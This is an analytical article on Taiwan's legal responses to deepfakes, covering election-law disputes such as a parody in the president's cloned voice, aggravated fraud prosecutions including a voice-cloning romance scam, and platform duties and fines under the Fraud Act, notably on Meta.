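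Prosecutors in Yunlin county cited the seven-year maximum in October 2026, when they opened an investigation into a deepfake about the private life of the candidate Liu Chien-kuo. SET News reported that the video, which linked Liu to several female politicians, was spreading in local chat groups. Chen's lawyers had cited the same maximum in September. In both cases it was a warning at the start of an investigation, whereas Wu's case, which prosecutors had already resolved, ended with the lesser offence.

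### A parody in the president's voice

At the committee hearing in July, Hsu also objected to the Interior Ministry's instruction that police departments form teams against disinformation. She said it made junior officers judge political speech and gave them a few hours to decide questions that take courts months. A dispute of that kind began eight days later.

On 24 July, Wei Chun-yu, a former KMT official who makes satirical videos, released a clip about cooking oil contaminated with benzopyrene. The KMT had planned a protest for the next day over the government's handling of the scandal. The clip's narrator introduced itself as benzopyrene, "a Group 1 carcinogen", in a voice that Lin calls nearly indistinguishable from President Lai's.

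Wei said police visited him at home within two days and asked whether the video was his and whether he intended to remove it. The National Police Agency replied that they had come only to verify facts and had never asked him to take it down. The Criminal Investigation Bureau found signs of AI-generated audio, and the Interior Ministry suggested the video might amount to forgery, defamation and a breach of personal data law. The Presidential Office argued that the law protects parody but not the unauthorised use of someone's voice. The KMT accused the government of selective enforcement and attempted censorship. The video was still online on 1 October.

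None of the laws the ministry named was an election law. Lai was not a candidate, and the video appeared more than 120 days before the vote, probably before the removal procedure opened. It is also doubtful that the video would have counted as a deepfake under the election act, because hardly anyone could have believed that the president was introducing himself as a chemical in cooking oil, though the voice may have fooled people.

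Lin worries that Article 51-3 gives police the power to define satire. In this dispute, though, the police did not rely on that article, and the older offences do not include its test of whether people could mistake the material for real. The Presidential Office's distinction would also leave little room for parody that depends on imitation, at least when the imitation is computer-generated.

Lin compares Taiwan's law with one in California, which let candidates, election officials and voters who had received a deceptive deepfake sue the person who spread it. A federal judge blocked that law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 on free speech grounds. Taiwan's removal procedure is narrower because only the person shown can start it. Nobody has challenged it in court, but Lin points out that no case has tested it either.

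A cabinet bill from January 2026 would create a broader criminal rule. The Taipei Times reported that the maximum penalty for publicly insulting someone with a deepfake, or by other online means, would be two years in prison and a NT$200,000 fine. For spreading a damaging claim about someone in the same way, the limits would be three years and NT$300,000. The bill would also extend aggravated defamation to audio, video and electronic material, which would settle the point Chu Yu-chen raised too late in the Supreme Court.

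The cabinet sent the bill to the legislature, and the account of Wu's case in October does not indicate that the new penalties applied to his post in June. The new penalties would cover anybody at any time of year, which would partly close the gap Lin describes, but they would not require platforms to remove anything. The proposed insult offence, as reported, does not require anyone to be fooled, so the maker of a parody like Wei's could be prosecuted even if every viewer recognised it as parody.

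## Deepfake fraud and platforms' duties over impersonation ads

Fraudsters who use deepfakes can go to prison for aggravated fraud, but only if the police can find them. Taiwan has therefore also imposed duties on the platforms that sell them ads, first for investment ads in 2023 and then, under the Fraud Act, for all fraudulent ads.

### Deepfakes as aggravated fraud

Article 339-4 of the Criminal Code lists the circumstances that turn ordinary fraud into aggravated fraud. It already covered posing as a government agency or official, acting in a group of three or more, and using broadcasting, the internet or other media to reach the public. A 2023 amendment, which took effect on 2 June that year according to the Taipei District Court, added the use of computer-made false images, sounds or electronic records of another person. The Taipei Times reported that officials justified the change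 by arguing that such material spreads easily and is hard to tell from the real thing. Fraud involving any of the listed circumstances carries a sentence of one to seven years and a fine of up to NT$1 million.

The new clause does not require AI. In December 2024 the New Taipei District Court applied it to two photographs that a man had edited for a friend. The friend had met a woman on Tinder while posing as a trainee prosecutor called Su Cheng-sen, and told her he needed phones for his training. The photographs showed a health insurance card in Su's name and an office with his nameplate. The woman handed over 14 iPhones, worth about NT$694,000, and about NT$530,000 in money and meals.

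The editor argued that he had only helped, like someone who lends a bank account to a fraud ring, and had received none of the proceeds. The court treated him as a full participant because the photographs were part of the deception. It sentenced him to a year and four months in prison. His friend received three and a half years for forging promissory notes, the more serious offence.

No prosecutor called Su Cheng-sen existed. The court held that this made no difference to the charge of posing as an official, but it did not consider whether the deepfake clause, which refers to "another person", requires that person to be real. The sentencing range would have been the same either way. If the judgment is right, the clause covers any doctored photograph of an identity card, and so applies to much more than what is usually called a deepfake.

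The clause may also be too narrow because it applies only to fraud under Article 339, which involves deceiving a person. In February 2026 the Taipei Times reported that a Taichung-based ring had used deepfake faces to get into accounts in e-CNY, China's digital currency, and transfer the money. If the faces fooled only an automated identity check, the separate offence of computer fraud would seem to fit better.

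### Combined methods and the voice-cloning case

The Fraud Act raises the sentence by half when three or more people commit fraud together and also use another of the listed methods, as the Ministry of Justice explained when the act passed. Both the minimum and maximum rise, so a range of one to seven years becomes 18 months to ten and a half years. The two men in the New Taipei case combined a fake official with fake photographs, but the increase would not apply to two people doing the same today because it requires at least three. Anyone who organises or directs a criminal group that qualifies for the increase faces five to 12 years.

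The act also sets heavier sentences for frauds involving large sums. In January 2026 an amendment lowered the threshold for these from NT$5 million to NT$1 million. Frauds at the new threshold carry three to ten years, and the amendment introduced a minimum of seven years for those of NT$100 million or more. The woman in the New Taipei case lost about NT$1.2 million in phones, money and meals, so the same fraud today would carry three to ten years.

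The deepfake clause may add nothing against a large ring. Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) reports that Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people on 2 September 2026 for a scheme that allegedly took at least NT$900 million from more than 20,000 victims, or roughly NT$45,000 each. One team attracted men through dating profiles with photographs of women. A second team, posing as those women, persuaded the men to buy fish oil or power banks to help them meet sales targets. Others then kept up the romance and asked for gifts and for money to cover medical expenses and beauty courses.

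Women who worked for the ring went on dates with the victims, so the voice on the phone had to match the woman the victim met. Lin Chang-shun (2026) reports for the Central News Agency that the ring's engineer built software that learned the women's voices, and that other members then used those voices in calls.

The reported charges are under the Fraud Act, the money laundering law and the provisions on internet fraud by three or more people. Neither report mentions the deepfake clause. Its wording would probably cover the software even though the women were in on the scheme, because they never spoke the words it produced. But a group of three that uses the internet to reach the public already faces a sentencing range increased by one half, and using a deepfake does not increase it further. The scheme also began in 2022, before the clause existed. Prosecutors are seeking at least 25 years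 for the alleged leader and 18 for his wife, more than the maximum for a single fraud, presumably because they count each victim separately.

Convictions under the deepfake clause will be a poor measure of how often fraudsters use deepfakes, because prosecutors can obtain the same sentences without proving how a voice or picture was made.

### The 2023 rule on investment ads

Article 70-1 of the Securities Investment Trust and Consulting Act requires platforms to remove unlawful investment ads. The Taipei Times reported that police rules of September 2023 required platforms to do so within 24 hours of receiving a notice. The fine was NT$120,000 for each of the first five breaches and NT$600,000 for each one after that. Fraudsters had used the names of Jensen Huang, the co-founder of Nvidia, and Sophie Chang, the wife of the founder of the chipmaker TSMC, among others.

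The rule did not cover ads in which a fake doctor sold pills, because pills are not an investment. The 24-hour period began when the paper notice arrived, although police could also send an email. Paper notices caused problems again two years later.

### What the Fraud Act requires of platforms

The act, as published by the Presidential Office on 31 July 2024, applies to companies that sell online advertising to the public in Taiwan and exceed a size set by the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA). In September 2024 the ministry named Google, Meta, TikTok and LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) listed their six services as Google, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, LINE and TikTok.

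Each company must publish its contact details. A company with no office in Taiwan must appoint a local representative, who receives official documents and helps it comply. Foreign sites that host sexual deepfakes have no equivalent duty, which is one reason the health ministry worried that its orders to them might be void.

Before running an ad, the platform must verify the identity of the advertiser and whoever is paying. *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a 2025 guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, lists one-time passwords and comparison with bank accounts among the acceptable methods. Platforms must also write a fraud prevention plan and publish a yearly report on the ads they removed and the accounts they suspended.

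The ad must be labelled as an ad and name both the advertiser and the funder. If both have passed the identity check and the platform rates them as low-risk, the ad can name just one of them. These duties took effect on 1 January 2025.

An ad must also disclose any deepfake or AI-generated likeness of a person. According to Winkler Partners, platforms should ask their clients to declare this, but a fraudster using Jensen Huang's likeness is unlikely to do so. The requirement is more useful for enforcement against platforms, because MODA can in principle fine them for a missing label without proving fraud. The duty applies whether or not the person consented, so a legitimate shop that labels a fabricated celebrity endorsement has complied with it, and the celebrity would have to rely on other laws.

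Once a platform knows an ad is fraudulent, it must take the ad down or restrict access to it. If the police, MODA or another authority gives notice, the platform has 24 hours to do so, half the time the election laws allow, and no forensic finding is needed first. The platform must also suspend the account that placed the ad for a reasonable period. It must give the police what it knows about the advertiser and funder, along with any phone numbers and messaging accounts in the ad.

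A platform that breaks these rules is jointly liable, with the advertiser and the funder, to people who lost money because they believed the ad. Suppose a fake video of Huang starts running on Monday and the police notify the platform at noon on Wednesday. Someone who pays the fraudsters on Tuesday can hold the platform liable under this rule only by showing that it already knew about the fraud. If the ad is still up on Thursday afternoon, the platform has missed its deadline, and anyone the ad then deceives can claim the whole loss from it. The act makes such claims easier to bring by postponing court fees and letting victims choose one among them to sue for all.

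These rules give platforms a reason to remove too much. They may have to compensate victims if they leave a fraudulent ad up, but are exempt from damages if they remove a lawful ad in carrying out the act. Platforms must be objective, diligent and prompt when they suspend an account, but the act provides no appeal for the advertiser. For ordinary advertising, the harm is mostly lost sales. Article 33 is more worrying because it requires platforms to restrict any content, including unpaid posts, as soon as the police or a ministry notifies them of suspected fraud. No court reviews the suspicion first, although the 2024 text sets no fine for disobeying this article.

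### Fines and blocking

The fines in the 2024 text depend on the duty and on how serious the breach is.

| Breach | Ordinary fine | Fine for a serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| No local representative, late removal after notice, or failure to suspend an account after police notice | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million | NT$2.5 million to NT$100 million |
| No identity check, missing disclosures or labels, or failure to give the police details of a fraudulent ad | NT$200,000 to NT$5 million | NT$1 million to NT$25 million |
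| Failure to give investigators stored records within three days | NT$100,000 to NT$2 million | NT$500,000 to NT$10 million |

MODA can repeat a fine until the company complies. The act forbids fraudulent ads, but a company can be fined for carrying one only if it leaves the ad up after an official notice.

For serious breaches in the first row, MODA can also convene a panel of experts and order internet providers to slow traffic to the platform. If the platform still does not comply, MODA can order the providers to block it. If a company refuses to appoint a representative, MODA can order a block without slowing traffic first. The 2024 text left the cabinet to decide when these powers would take effect.

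Article 42 involves none of these steps and applied from the beginning. In urgent cases, it allows the police or a responsible ministry to have internet providers block access, to keep the public away from fraud websites. Article 42 is the most likely basis for the reported one-year block of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, from December 2025. MODA had not included the app in its 2024 list of platforms with advertising duties. There are good grounds to object to this use of Article 42. A social network on which some users commit fraud is not obviously a "fraud website", a year is a long time for an urgent measure, and a block also cuts off lawful users.

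### The fines on Meta

On 25 April 2025 the Criminal Investigation Bureau asked MODA to fine Meta for failing to disclose who had sponsored 15 scam ads, according to Taiwan News. In May the ministry imposed the act's first fine, NT$1 million for two ads. Two larger fines followed that summer.

| Fine in 2025 | Cases | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 2 ads without disclosure | NT$1 million | NT$500,000 |
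| About six weeks later | 23 ads without disclosure | NT$15 million | About NT$652,000 |
| August | 1,763 reported breaches, including 77 late removals | NT$2.5 million | About NT$1,400 per reported breach, or NT$32,500 per late removal |

In its English release, the Ministry of Digital Affairs gave the first fine as NT$50,000 per ad, which must be a misprint because the legal minimum is NT$200,000.

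Huang Yen-nun, then the digital minister, told legislators that the ministry had fined Meta for only two ads because Facebook had removed the others within 24 hours of notice, the Taipei Times reported. This reason is strange because the police had complained about missing disclosures, and an ad that doesn't name its sponsor breaks the rule as soon as it runs, however quickly the platform removes it. Huang in effect let Meta make up for missing disclosures by complying with a different duty, to remove ads after notice. Hung Meng-kai, a KMT legislator who had attacked the ministry for acting slowly, asked, "Just how unequal is our relationship with Meta?"

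The ministry was much stricter with the second fine, of NT$15 million. It found "a major systematic oversight" in Facebook's management of ads and gave Meta 30 days to correct it, according to the Taipei Times. A single fine that large for missing disclosures is possible only in the range for serious breaches, NT$1 million to NT$25 million. The ministry could have stayed within the ordinary range by fining each ad separately, but a single fine seems more likely because the total does not divide evenly among the 23 ads and the ministry described one failure of management.

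The August fine of NT$2.5 million arose from notices sent by the Taipei city government. Meta had removed about 95% of the ads in time, the Taipei Times reported. Apart from the 77 late removals, the other 1,686 reported breaches concerned information about advertisers, which Meta later gave to the police. The fine was the minimum for a serious case of late removal. Fining each late removal separately would have cost Meta at least NT$38.5 million. Under the 2023 police rules, the total would have been NT$43.8 million if all 77 had involved investment ads.

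Winkler Partners had concluded from the first fine that MODA would penalise each ad separately, so a company with many ads could face a large total. By August, MODA was treating a large number of breaches as one systemic failure, so the fine per breach was very small.

Meta had an excuse, because the city had sent its notices on paper every day or two, and staff had to type out web addresses in which a 1 looks like a lower-case L and a 0 like a capital O. The Ministry of Digital Affairs largely accepts this account in *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. From 1 September 2025 the ministry let every local government report ads through an electronic system, but it also ordered Meta to improve its handling of paper notices. By then it had fined Meta a total of NT$18.5 million, or about US$617,000.

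### Whether the duties reduce fraud

Police were frustrated well before the August fine. Facebook had removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of 2025, but officers told Taiwan News of an "endless loop" in which they reported an ad, Meta removed it and the same ad reappeared. Huang Kuo-shih, of the cabinet's anti-fraud office, doubted Meta's claim that it was using AI against scams, because the ads kept coming back. In response to the first fine, Meta said it took its responsibility to prevent fraud seriously and would keep working with the government.

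The removal rules cannot stop ads from returning, because a platform can meet every deadline by removing each reported ad within 24 hours, even if it accepts a new copy the next day. Only the identity checks and suspensions make it harder for the same person to come back, so Meta's failure to name its advertisers matters more than the fines for it might suggest. Fraudsters can still get around these checks by buying accounts from others. The Taichung ring that used deepfake faces also created social media accounts to sell to fraud operations abroad.

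In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs published figures from the four companies. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan on its own initiative between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, and disabled more than 40,000 accounts that placed them. TikTok had removed 45,063 scam ads over two quarters after reports from the authorities, and acted against 784 advertisers. LINE had acted against 142,006 accounts since November 2024. Google's figure, 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed in 2025, covers every kind of violation worldwide.

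Meta's total suggests that the company does far more than respond to police notices. The figure doesn't contradict the police, who see only the ads that get through. If Meta's two numbers cover the same period, each disabled account had placed an average of about 270 scam ads. TikTok's average was 57 per advertiser. Stopping one advertiser early therefore avoids many removals.

The platforms' removal figures do not show that fraud has fallen. A platform may remove more ads because it has become better at finding them or because fraudsters are placing more, and Meta's count begins before the act existed. The companies also do not separate deepfakes from other scam ads, so their figures cannot confirm a claim by Audrey Tang, a former digital minister, that deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. A better test would compare losses from impersonation ads before and after January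 2025, when the identity checks began.
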